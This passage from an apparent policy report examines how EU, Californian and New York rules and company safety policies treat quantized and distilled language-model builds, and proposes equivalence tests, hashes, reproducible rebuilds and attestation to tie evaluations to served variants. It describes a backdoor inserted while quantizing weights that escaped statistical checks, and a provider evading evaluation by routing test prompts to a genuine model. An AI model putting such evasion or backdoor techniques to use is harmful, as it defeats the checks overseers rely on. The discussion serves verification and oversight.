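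The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this question. The Commission notes that distillation, quantization and the merging of weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it interprets "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run and includes all later work on the model by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release.

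Under this approach, a quantized variant counts as the same model because it shares the original's training lineage. A provider that replaces its 16-bit service with its own 2-bit build is offering the same model, however badly the build performs. The provider must still update the documentation and, if the model presents systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the model's lifecycle.

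Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

| Who makes the quantized build | Status under the guidelines | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider, or a contractor working for it | Same model | The provider's existing duties continue |
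| Another company, using little compute | Modified model, normally with no new provider | The other company has no provider duties for the build |
| Another company, using over a third of the original training compute | Modified model with a new provider | The new provider documents the modification, and takes on the systemic-risk duties if the original model had them |

The legal status of a quantized model can depend on whether its maker was acting for the original developer. NVIDIA's NVFP4 build of Kimi K3 belongs to the lifecycle of Moonshot AI's model if NVIDIA made it on Moonshot's behalf. If NVIDIA made it independently, NVIDIA is a downstream modifier and probably isn't a provider.

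It is less clear how far the original provider must account for other people's builds. The Commission argues that a provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change the systemic risk. By the same reasoning, a provider that publishes its weights could well be expected to foresee 4-bit copies like Unsloth's.

The guidelines show how the European Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the Commission says it will enforce providers' duties, including through fines, from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

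### How far quantization falls below the threshold

The Commission offers a formula for estimating the training compute of many large language models:

$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens takes about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so the one-third threshold is $2.1 \times 10^{24}$.

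Suppose a company makes a 4-bit build of this model with 128 calibration texts of 2,048 tokens each, or 262,144 tokens in total. Calibration only runs the text forwards through the model, which takes about two operations per weight and token instead of six:

$$2 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times 262{,}144 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{16}.$$

That is about 57 million times below the threshold. The calculation leaves out the work of choosing the rounded values. GPTQ took roughly four GPU-hours to quantize models with about 175 billion weights. At 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilization, figures the Commission uses in one of its examples, four GPU-hours come to about $2.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which is still about a million times below the threshold.

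Quantization-aware training uses far more compute, because it updates the weights. Training the 70B model on another billion tokens takes $4.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, one 5,000th of the threshold, so the company would need five trillion tokens to reach it. Using 4-bit arithmetic wouldn't change the number of operations counted, because the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision.

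A lower threshold applies if the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, it is a third of $10^{23}$ floating-point operations, the level above which the Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose. In the example, the company would reach this threshold by training on 79 billion tokens. A large training project could do that, but calibration uses only about 1/900,000 of the threshold compute.

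The Commission chose a compute threshold because it expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly. Compute may be a reasonable measure for further training, where more compute usually means more new data, but it is a poor measure for quantization, since two 4-bit methods that use similar amounts of compute can have very different effects on refusals. A regulator could in principle find that a modification that used little compute had changed the systemic risk significantly, because the one-third rule is only indicative and the Commission promises to assess individual cases. But the guidelines contain no example of this, and the Commission expects few current modifications to meet the threshold.

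Distillation is harder to classify. The Commission mentions it with quantization as something a provider may do while developing a model. But a student model with its own large pre-training run seems to start a new lifecycle, even if the provider is the same.

A student model that another company trains could fall outside the rules altogether. Training a student with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens would take $4.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which is below the $10^{23}$ indicator. Generating all the training text with a 70B teacher would take another $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, but those count only toward the total for systemic risk, and only if the text isn't publicly accessible. The compute used to train the teacher doesn't count toward either figure.

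### What "model" means in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice gives more detail on what providers of systemic-risk models should do. It is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the part on safety and security. The list doesn't include Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, whose open models are among the most widely quantized. The Act still applies to any systemic-risk models these companies have on the EU market.

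The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* says that one model can have many versions, such as ones with different fine-tuning, tools or safety measures. When signatories assess and reduce systemic risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safety measures, and the versions in wide use. When signatories compare one model with another, "model" means a single version.

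The examples don't include quantization, but they aren't exhaustive. If a company develops a model in BF16 and serves most of its customers an FP8 build, that build is a version in wide use, so the company's risk assessment has to cover it. The definition of "use" includes use by other actors, so the assessment might even have to cover a popular third-party build.

An assessment can cover a version without repeating every test on it. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model, and when they have to repeat it, they can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. Capability results at full precision may well qualify, since they give a rough upper bound on what a quantized build can do. Refusal results are harder to reuse, particularly for a 4-bit build.

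Outside evaluators may never see the variant that most people use. After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators access to the most capable versions on the market and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safety measures. This access helps evaluators find dangerous capabilities, but it wouldn't reveal whether a widely used FP8 or FP4 build refuses less often than the most capable version.

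### When is a version "similarly safe or safer"?

Signatories to the code have fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, they don't have to arrange independent external evaluations of the risk in question. The reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment, and the report on it must have reached the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. Models released before the code was published can also serve as references.

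A developer might use this rule to compare a 4-bit build with its own 16-bit original. The build would have to meet three criteria for each systemic risk:

| Criterion | How a 4-bit build might do |
|---|---|
| The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen | Probably met if both run on the developer's servers, but doubtful if the 4-bit build is a public download and the original isn't |
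| Its scores on short tests of general and risk-related capabilities are no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error | Usually met |
| No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased | Uncertain without a test of refusals |

If the original model is already available for public download, a 4-bit copy may not create a new way to cause harm, but it can make an existing one cheaper.

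The capability criterion allows no score higher than the reference model's, so it would be almost impossible to meet without a margin for small increases. If ten benchmark scores were each equally likely to rise or fall slightly, independently of one another, the chance of at least one rising would be 99.9%. FriendliAI's 3-bit build of Qwen3.8 27B slightly outscored the original on GPQA Diamond. The chapter allows for measurement error and lets developers disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. It also calls for a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty, but gives no number.

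An equivalence test could supply one. In the earlier example with 1,000 shared questions, the 90% interval for the difference was ±1.5 points. Only the upper end matters here, because a build that loses capability still meets the criterion. The developer would have to justify treating a possible gain of 1.5 points as negligible.

Badly damaged builds easily meet this criterion. A 2-bit build that fails most technical questions scores below its reference on everything, so only the criterion on known differences could exclude it. The chapter lists training a model to refuse certain requests as a safety measure, so a developer who finds that quantization has removed many of those refusals knows of a relevant difference and has to consider whether it materially increases the risk.

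The word "known" leaves a loophole, because a developer who never tests the quantized build's refusals won't know of any difference. The AI Office could respond that published evidence of lost refusals in other 4-bit builds is a reasonable ground for concern. This seems the better reading, since the chapter tells developers to allow for uncertainty and to interpret its rules in light of their purpose. But the effect on refusals differs between models and methods, so a developer could argue that results for other builds are no evidence about its own, and the chapter doesn't settle the question.

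### Reporting a new variant

Before releasing a systemic-risk model, signatories have to send the AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe the versions that are or will be available, including differences in their risks and safety measures. A company that offers both a BF16 and an FP4 variant could meet this requirement by listing them separately and reporting how often each refuses harmful requests. But Measure 7.1 doesn't mention numerical precision, so a company that believes the variants are equally safe could describe them as one version.

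Customers may not learn which precision a company serves, even if the AI Office knows. Signatories have to publish a summary of the Model Report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive information.

Under Measure 7.6, the main reason a company must update the report is that it has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined its case for calling the risks acceptable. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or "affordances" (roughly, what its setup allows it to do), which could come from further post-training, new tools or more computation at the time of use. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before offering the changed version.

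If a company's safety case relies on the model refusing 98% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and a planned FP4 build refuses only 80%, the company would very probably have to update the report before serving that build. It probably wouldn't have to if the build refused 97.8%. The company can tell these cases apart only by testing the build, but Measure 7.6 applies only once the company has grounds for concern.

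Another part of the chapter partly addresses this problem by requiring signatories to run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points they choose and justify in advance. The suggested triggers include elapsed time, development stage, user access and how much computation the model uses when it runs. A company could make any change of number format a trigger, but it doesn't have to.

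Quantization can also count as a change in computation at the time of use. If a company used the extra speed to give users more attempts at each task, it might need to update its report even if each answer was as safe as before.

Signatories also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed. A company that started serving a quantized version without a new report might therefore have to describe the change within six months. It could avoid this by claiming that none of these had changed, but that claim again depends on whether it tested the quantized version.

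### US state laws

California was the first US state to regulate developers of frontier models directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers foundation models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other material modifications. The 70B model in the earlier example used about one-sixteenth of that amount, and most models that people quantize for home use also fall below the threshold.

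A quantized build of a model above this limit still comes from the same training, so it is probably still legally a frontier model. But the law's duties apply to developers who train frontier models, so a company that only quantizes one and publishes the result doesn't appear to be covered.

For the developer, the main question is whether the build needs a new transparency report. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, developers must publish one before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The act doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenues above $500 million, according to the law firm ZwillGen) to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. A large developer can therefore choose its own test, as long as it publishes it. Smaller frontier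 developers also have to decide, but don't have to publish a framework.

A possible definition comes from another California law, which requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, including after a "substantial modification". The law defines this as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance. If a court applied this definition to frontier models, the effect of quantization would matter more than the method. The 4-bit build of Llama's 405B model that did badly on instruction following would probably qualify as substantially modified, while an 8-bit build with unchanged scores probably wouldn't. But the frontier law is concerned with catastrophic risk, so a court might also ask whether the change affects that risk.

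California's legislature had considered a clearer rule a year earlier in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The bill had a separate category for "derivatives" of a covered model, which included copies with post-training modifications other than fine-tuning. That description fits ordinary quantization well. Developers would have had to consider the risks of such copies as well as those of the original.

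The current law does forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Suppose a company publishes refusal results for its BF16 build but knowingly serves an FP4 build that refuses far fewer requests for help with weapons. The published results might then be misleading, even if the company had decided that the FP4 build wasn't substantially modified. This rule wouldn't help a customer worried about small losses of accuracy or more stereotyped answers, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

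State bills differ in how they treat distillation. California counts the operations used to train a model, so a student trained with much less compute than its teacher can fall below the limit even if it is nearly as capable. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

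The June 2025 version defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ fall outside this definition because they don't train a second model. Quantization-aware distillation is less clear, because the student model is smaller than its teacher only in that it takes up less memory. To be covered, it would also have to cost more than $5 million, and few such projects are likely to cost that much.

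### Company safety policies

Since California lets large developers decide what counts as a substantial modification, their own policies matter a great deal. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed the versions in force in November 2025. They called for a new assessment under these conditions:

| Policy | When an updated model needed a new assessment |
|---|---|
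| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | It was notably more capable in risky areas, defined as at least four times the "effective compute", or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | An update or distilled model was unexpectedly much more capable, or a significant change in deployment meant that existing reports no longer reasonably applied |
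| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | A later version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better |

Anthropic's measure of effective compute combines the amount of training with improvements in methods and data. Quantization adds to none of these, so a quantized build would never have reached the fourfold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's conditions would also not have covered a build whose only change was a loss of refusals.

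OpenAI's condition on deployment was the broadest of the three. Its examples were enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. Switching to 4-bit weights isn't one of them, but it could qualify if it made the company's report on its safeguards unreliable. Someone at OpenAI would first have to notice that the model's behaviour had changed, as under Measure 7.6 of the EU's code.

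Focusing on increases in capability makes sense because the policies exist mainly to catch models that could enable serious harm, and a quantized build can seldom do more than its original. OpenAI's framework also called for capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, at the most capable settings, so the results should hold for most quantized builds. This focus works less well once a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company relies partly on refusals to keep it safe, because quantization can weaken that safeguard without making the model more capable.

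In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its safety policy with a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0, which relies on regular risk reports. A report on the risks of all the company's deployed models could include quantized variants more naturally than a rule triggered by a new model, provided that the company examines the variants separately.

### What system cards disclose

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, often cover more than one checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at a particular stage of training). OpenAI's December 2024 card for its o1 model reported results for both a near-final checkpoint and the released one. OpenAI had improved the model between the two, mainly in how well it followed instructions and formats. The company judged that its earlier tests for severe risks still applied because the base model was the same.

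The card also warned that the production model's exact results might vary slightly with system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. Quantization could be one of those factors. The warning gives no upper limit on the variation and doesn't specify which number format OpenAI tested or served, so a reader couldn't use it to distinguish a harmless software change from a new 4-bit build.

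Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude 4 describes a similar practice. The company tested several snapshots during training and based its decision about safety protections on the release candidates and the trend across snapshots. Testing several snapshots can show that a dangerous capability is growing steadily, or that one unusual result was noise. But a trend across training is weak evidence of how later rounding will affect the model, because rounding changes the weights differently than further training does.

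OpenAI's card for the gpt-oss models gives more detail about precision by listing the number format and the weights that use it. OpenAI had to disclose this in practice because anyone who downloads the files can see how the weights are stored, a pressure that developers of hosted models don't face.

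## How should an evaluation or certificate be tied to the variant served?

It makes sense for most developers to test dangerous capabilities once, on the most capable build, and to test refusals and other safeguards on every variant they serve. The record of the results should identify the exact weights, software and settings tested, so that others can tell when a later change has made the tests out of date. Hashes and signatures can tie this record to a file, and special hardware can tie it to a running server, but none of them shows that the model is safe.

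### Four ways to divide the testing

| Arrangement | Cost | What it covers | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate every build in full | Highest, because expert tests and long agent tasks are repeated for each build | The variants tested | Impractical with dozens of builds |
| Evaluate one build in full and run a smaller equivalence test on the others | One full evaluation, plus hundreds or thousands of prompts per build | The behaviours in the smaller test | Misses changes in anything else |
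| Certify a family of builds within stated tolerances | One full evaluation, plus tests on a sample of builds | Every build within the tolerances | Easily measured properties don't predict refusals |
| Test the most capable build for dangerous capability and each served variant for safeguards | One set of capability tests, plus a safeguard test per variant | Serious misuse | Misses lost usefulness, and the capability bound has exceptions |

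Kaya concludes that each 4-bit build has to be compared with its original, since neither bits per weight nor fit to harmless text predicted which builds would refuse differently. This is a reason not to issue one certificate for a whole family of builds, but it doesn't mean every build needs a full evaluation. Kaya used a smaller test on paired prompts, with an 8-bit build as the baseline.

A family certificate that covers "all 4-bit GPTQ builds of this model calibrated on this collection of text" may still be too broad. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* describes an experiment with GPTQ and AWQ builds calibrated on five random samples of the same collection. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the sample. The differences were small, but they show that builds can behave differently even when they share a method and a calibration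 collection.

Testing a sample of the family gives only a weak guarantee about the rest. If 59 randomly chosen builds all pass, the developer can be 95% confident only that no more than about 5% of the family is faulty. Few developers would test 59 builds rather than just the one they serve. Family certificates make more sense at 8 bits, or for builds that differ only in the compiler used to make the quantization tool.

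Splitting the tests by purpose works better because quantization affects capability and refusal differently. Suppose a company offers BF16, FP8 and FP4 weights, each with two cache settings. It could run the expensive tests for weapons and cyberattack skills only on the BF16 build, and run the safeguard tests on all six variants. If it used unlearning or quantization-aware training, it would still need the extra capability tests described earlier.

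This arrangement addresses misuse but doesn't check whether the model still performs its intended task. A company that advertises a variant's accuracy should add an equivalence test for accuracy.

### How large the smaller test must be

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* estimates the size of an equivalence test from 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. For a changed-answer share $d$ and a margin $m$, the number of questions is

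$$n = d\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2.$$

With the typical share on MMLU, 14.0%, and a margin of ±2 points, this gives 2,164 questions. The paper describes this as enough for a build with no true net shift to pass 80% of the time, but the formula actually gives about 60%. The build passes only if the measured shift is within 0.842 standard errors of zero in *either* direction, and chance alone pushes it outside that range 40% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80%, and requires about 39% more questions:

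| Benchmark | Typical changed-answer share | Published number for ±2 points | Number for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.3% | 827 | about 1,150 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |

Although GPQA is harder than MMLU, it takes fewer GPQA questions to show that a compressed model scores within two points of the original, because compression changed fewer of the model's answers on GPQA. Even so, GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are usually too few.

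Refusal tests can need more prompts. In Kaya's forced-start test, 18.0% of the labels for Qwen2.5-3B changed at 4 bits. At that rate, an evaluator needs about 620 prompts for a margin of ±5 points and about 3,900 for ±2. Kaya used 562 prompts and a margin of ±5. Based on the judge model's labels, the 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B were equivalent to their originals, but the intervals from the human labels were too wide to confirm this.

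A certificate that requires a build to pass several tests needs even larger tests. If a build is truly equivalent in five respects and has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* audited 16 published claims, from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None of the sources had set a numerical margin in advance or released the answers to individual questions for the tasks behind its claim. Five reported too little for anyone to assess the claim numerically. The paper therefore recommends that those who publish such claims declare a margin, test against it, report the share of answers that changed alongside the net shift, compare the number of questions with the number required, and release the individual answers.

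### Precedents from other fields

MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark for the speed of AI hardware, has long had to decide how much quantization is acceptable, because a company could otherwise win with a faster but much less accurate model. The *Submission Guidelines*, in a copy from November 2024, require entries in the "closed" division to reach 99% or 99.9% of the reference accuracy, depending on the task. The reference models are mostly FP32. Companies may alter the weights only by quantizing them, and must submit a document about calibration a week before the deadline.

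In Dell Technologies' description of an earlier round, the closed division allows calibration but no retraining. The open division allows retraining and has no accuracy limit, but companies have to report the accuracy they obtained. A similar distinction would suit language models. A build whose weights were only rounded could qualify for a smaller test, while one that went through further training would need a full evaluation.

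MLPerf's percentage limits transfer less well to safety scores. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, a variant that keeps 99% of that score refuses 97.02%. The share it answers rises from 2% to 2.98%, so users get almost 50% more harmful answers. Even the stricter limit of 99.9% allows about 5% more. A safety margin should therefore limit the increase in failures instead of requiring the variant to keep a set percentage of the original score.

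AMD's *Model Accuracy Validation Methodology*, part of the documentation for its AI processors, separates the effect of quantization from that of the hardware. The user measures the accuracy of the original model, then of the quantized model on an ordinary processor, and then of the quantized model on AMD's chip. The last two results should agree within 1%. If they don't, the cause is something specific to the chip, such as its configuration or the software that runs the model. If the quantized model does badly on the ordinary processor too, the cause is the conversion or calibration.

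Language model providers could use the same steps, first comparing the reference and quantized builds in the same software, then comparing that quantized build with the live service. This would have helped interpret Kadadekar's results, where the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in different software from the GGUF builds. A 1% tolerance on average accuracy would still allow many individual answers to change.

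Aviation has a stricter version of this idea. Under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), an applicant identifies any conversion or optimization of a trained model and verifies that it hasn't harmed the properties the model needs. This principle applies directly to quantization, but the properties are harder to list for a chatbot than for an aircraft system. An aircraft system has a defined task and operating conditions, so its maker can write down what counts as harm. Users ask a chatbot for almost anything, in many languages, and some try to make it fail.

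The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices seek authorization for changes in advance. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. A language model developer could similarly commit in advance to the tests and margins for a move from FP8 to FP4. This would prevent it from choosing a generous margin after seeing the results.

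The FDA's approach relies on a manufacturer that controls the device and a regulator that reviews the plan, but anyone can quantize an open model without agreeing to its developer's plan. A chatbot also has no single intended use against which a regulator could judge a change.

### What hashes, signatures and rebuilds establish

A certificate has to identify the files it covers, and names and labels aren't enough. It can use a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the hash of a downloaded build matches the one in an evaluation report, the user has the build that the evaluators named.

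A digital signature also identifies who published a file. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, developers usually sign the full-precision weights, while users run a quantized build made by someone else. That person can sign the quantized file too, but the signature shows only where the file came from. A dishonest publisher could insert a backdoor while quantizing the weights, and the signature would still be valid.

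To show that a build came from particular weights, someone has to repeat the quantization and get the same file. Liu and Tsai write a build $Q$ as

$$Q = T(W, \theta, C, M; E),$$

where $T$ is the conversion, $W$ the original weights, $\theta$ the format chosen for each tensor, $C$ the calibration data, and $M$ the other contents of the file, such as the chat template. $E$ is the environment, meaning the version of the conversion tool, the compiler that built it, and the processor.

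The environment matters because processors can do the same calculation in different ways. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it does both operations in one step and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. A difference like this can lead llama.cpp to choose a different scale for a block of weights. In a test on a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, changing a compiler setting altered 0.22% of the weights in the 4-bit build. The effect on quality was negligible (a perplexity of 10.750 instead of 10.744), but the two builds had different hashes.

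Liu and Tsai examined the 198 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face that contained usable files. None recorded enough about the environment for an outsider to repeat the conversion from the record alone. Only 19 model cards listed the llama.cpp release, although 148 repositories had the necessary weights and calibration data available or pointed to a parent model that did.

Most of the missing information was easy to supply. Using only the model cards, Liu and Tsai reproduced just one of eight files from four repositories. Once they copied each tensor's format from the published file and used the right compiler setting, they reproduced seven on one type of processor and five on another. Disabling the one-step calculation made the 4-bit results agree across the tested machines, but llama.cpp didn't disable it by default as of September 2026.

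The calibration statistics have to come with the build, because a record that only names the calibration text is not enough to reproduce it exactly. When Liu and Tsai recalculated the statistics from the same text, the values differed by a median of about 0.005%, and quantizing with the new values changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

A verifier could instead accept a rebuild that is nearly identical, but attackers can hide changes within the tolerance. To allow for several possible environments, a verifier using Liu and Tsai's statistical check would have to accept up to about two million small changes among 1.1 billion 4-bit weights. A few well-chosen changes can be enough to alter the model's answers. Liu and Tsai changed the numbers for a single word so that the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and their statistics didn't detect the change.

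Checking random parts of the file doesn't solve this. If an attacker has altered six blocks, the verifier has to rebuild about 39% of the file for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact rebuilding. The person who quantizes the model would sign a list of all the inputs, independent parties would repeat the conversion, and their results would go into a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. Other users could then rely on the log instead of rebuilding the file themselves.

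Existing standards cover part of this. A draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), for example, records hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool. According to Liu and Tsai, neither this draft nor the other specifications they examined require the calibration statistics or enough detail about the environment for someone else to recreate it.

Even a perfect rebuild shows only that the publisher followed the stated procedure. The five Ollama files that Patodiya reproduced exactly still didn't work. Similarly, if an attacker has prepared full-precision weights that misbehave only after quantization, following the stated procedure still produces a model that misbehaves.

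### Showing which weights are running

A customer of a hosted service can't hash the provider's files, but *attestation* can give them evidence from the hardware about which software and weights are running. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. The hardware measures what has been loaded and signs the measurement with a key from its manufacturer. The customer then compares the measurement with the values in the evaluation record.

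Cai and colleagues measured the cost on one NVIDIA H100 GPU running Llama-3-8B:

| Measurement | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Time to first token, 64 simultaneous requests | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second, 64 simultaneous requests | 971 | 943 |

At the higher load, throughput fell by less than 3%. Throughput matters most to a busy provider because it charges by the token, and a slowdown this small seems acceptable. But these results come from a small model on a single GPU, and the overhead could differ for a model spread over many GPUs.

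Adoption is a larger obstacle. Providers have to offer attestation, and customers have to know which values to expect. Cai and colleagues note that this requires open-source serving software and a way to distribute or check hashes of the weights. The weights can stay secret, because an outside evaluator could record the hash of a closed model and customers could check that the service reports the same hash.

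The evidence also has to cover the server that answers the customer. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could recognize test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. It could similarly evade attestation by running one server in a protected environment and sending ordinary requests elsewhere. To prevent this, the encryption key for the customer's connection should exist only inside the protected environment.

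| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | Two files are identical | Who made the file, and from what |
| Valid signature | The holder of a key approved the file | Whether it came from the claimed weights |
| Exact rebuild | The file came from the stated inputs | Whether the inputs or method are any good |
| Attestation | A particular server has loaded the stated software and weights | Whether the hardware is trustworthy, and how the model behaves |

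All four could succeed for a model that complies with every harmful request, because they only connect test results to a variant. Any assurance about safety has to come from the tests.

### An example record for an FP8 service

Suppose a company evaluated its model in BF16 and now serves an FP8 build. An invented record for this service might look like this:

| Field | Entry | If it changes |
|---|---|---|
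| Reference build | Hash of the BF16 weights, with the date of the full evaluation | Record void |
| Served build | Hashes of the FP8 weights and tokenizer | Record void |
| Quantization | Round-to-nearest, FP8 (E4M3), one scale per 128 weights, output layer in BF16, 8.3 bits per weight, tool version and build settings | Record void |
| Arithmetic | FP8 weights and activations, with the name of the GPU program that multiplies them | Record void |
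| KV cache | 16-bit | Record void if the precision falls |
| Serving software | Version, hash of the installed software, GPU type | Repeat the refusal tests and compare with the old service |
| Settings | Chat template, system prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, content filters | Repeat every test that the setting could affect |
| Expiry | Six months after testing | Repeat all the tests below |

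The record needs a separate entry for arithmetic precision because, as *QuantiBias* explains, two servers can load identical files and still multiply the numbers at different precisions. The record also gives the measured bits per weight because labels are unreliable. One "2-bit" build in *QuantiBias* mixes nine formats and averages 2.79 bits per weight, with 2.14 in its largest layers and 4.53 in its output layer.

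The company then compares the FP8 service with the BF16 reference on identical prompts. It sets the limits before testing:

| Test | Prompts | Changes in each direction | Net shift, with 90% interval (points) | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of jailbreak prompts | 2,000 | 70 refusals lost, 60 gained | −0.5 (−1.4 to +0.4) | Fall of less than 2 | Pass |
| Refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous | 1,000 | 30 refusals gained, 20 lost | +1.0 (−0.2 to +2.2) | Rise of less than 3 | Pass |
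| Following instructions | 800 | 40 right answers lost, 24 gained | −2.0 (−3.6 to −0.4) | Change of less than 3 | Fail |

The model may have lost only two points on instruction following, but the data don't rule out a loss of more than three. The company could test more prompts under a plan set in advance, improve the build, or issue a record that doesn't cover instruction following.

The record should also explain each limit. The two-point limit on jailbreaks might be reasonable if the BF16 model already complies with a fifth of them and the company relies on other safeguards. For plain requests for help with a biological weapon, which the model almost always refuses, a two-point increase could mean several times as many harmful answers. That category needs its own test prompts and a much tighter limit.

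Some faults would not change any entry in the record. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs caused wrong results only for certain batch sizes, so a test run when traffic was low could have missed it. A provider therefore also needs to send some test prompts through the live service as ordinary requests, at different times of day.

### Ferrara's proposals

Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the model file on which it was run, and proposes that evaluations state the precision and configuration tested. Ferrara also recommends that evaluators retest quantized builds for bias in open-ended answers, and that certification tests include such answers in more than one language. Ferrara advises against requiring a particular remedy, because what works on one model may do nothing for another.

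Stating the configuration takes almost no effort and would help even if quantization turned out to be harmless, because readers could identify results that came from a different variant. A hash and the settings would be better than a precision label alone, for the reasons above.

According to *QuantiBias*, labels make builds sound 11% to 40% more compressed than they are. One "4-bit" build, for example, averages 5.24 bits. Ferrara's article overstates the problem and reverses its direction, claiming that labels understate compression "by a factor of three to 14". Those factors are roughly how much smaller the builds are than the 16-bit original.

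The case for retesting open-ended answers is good, but a certificate needs a clearer pass rule than the one in *QuantiBias*. That rule passes a build if its rate of stereotypes doesn't rise with compression while the standard safety scores stay flat. A model that gives stereotypes in a quarter of its answers at every precision would pass. The rule also sets no margin for the change. By Claude's count, the rate rose 2.8 points between the 4-bit and 1-bit builds. The 90% interval for this rise is about ±5.6 points, given 320 requests and treating the two sets of answers as independent. A certificate would need more requests and a limit on the rate itself as well as on the change.

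### Who should test third-party builds?

Running a full evaluation on every quantized build seems impractical for developers, because anyone can make one. Liu and Tsai found 23 quantized formats in a single repository. If all 198 repositories in their survey offered that many, there would be more than 4,500 builds, not counting less popular ones.

A brief check is much more feasible. Patodiya's 15-problem test took a median of 30 seconds per file. At that rate, one graphics card would take about 38 hours to test 4,500 files, excluding downloads. Larger models would need more time and better hardware. Comparing tensor hashes would avoid testing the same weights twice under different names.

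Patodiya proposes that registries such as Ollama's run this check before publishing a file. The registry would publish a build that solves at least nine of the 15 problems, unless its perplexity is many times that of the original. If a build does poorly but not disastrously, the registry would test it on the full set of 164 problems and publish it if it solves at least 17. If a build fails almost completely, the registry would try a calibrated version and withhold that format if the new version fails too. Patodiya ran the full set on 16 files from the middle group, and eight of them solved enough problems to be published.

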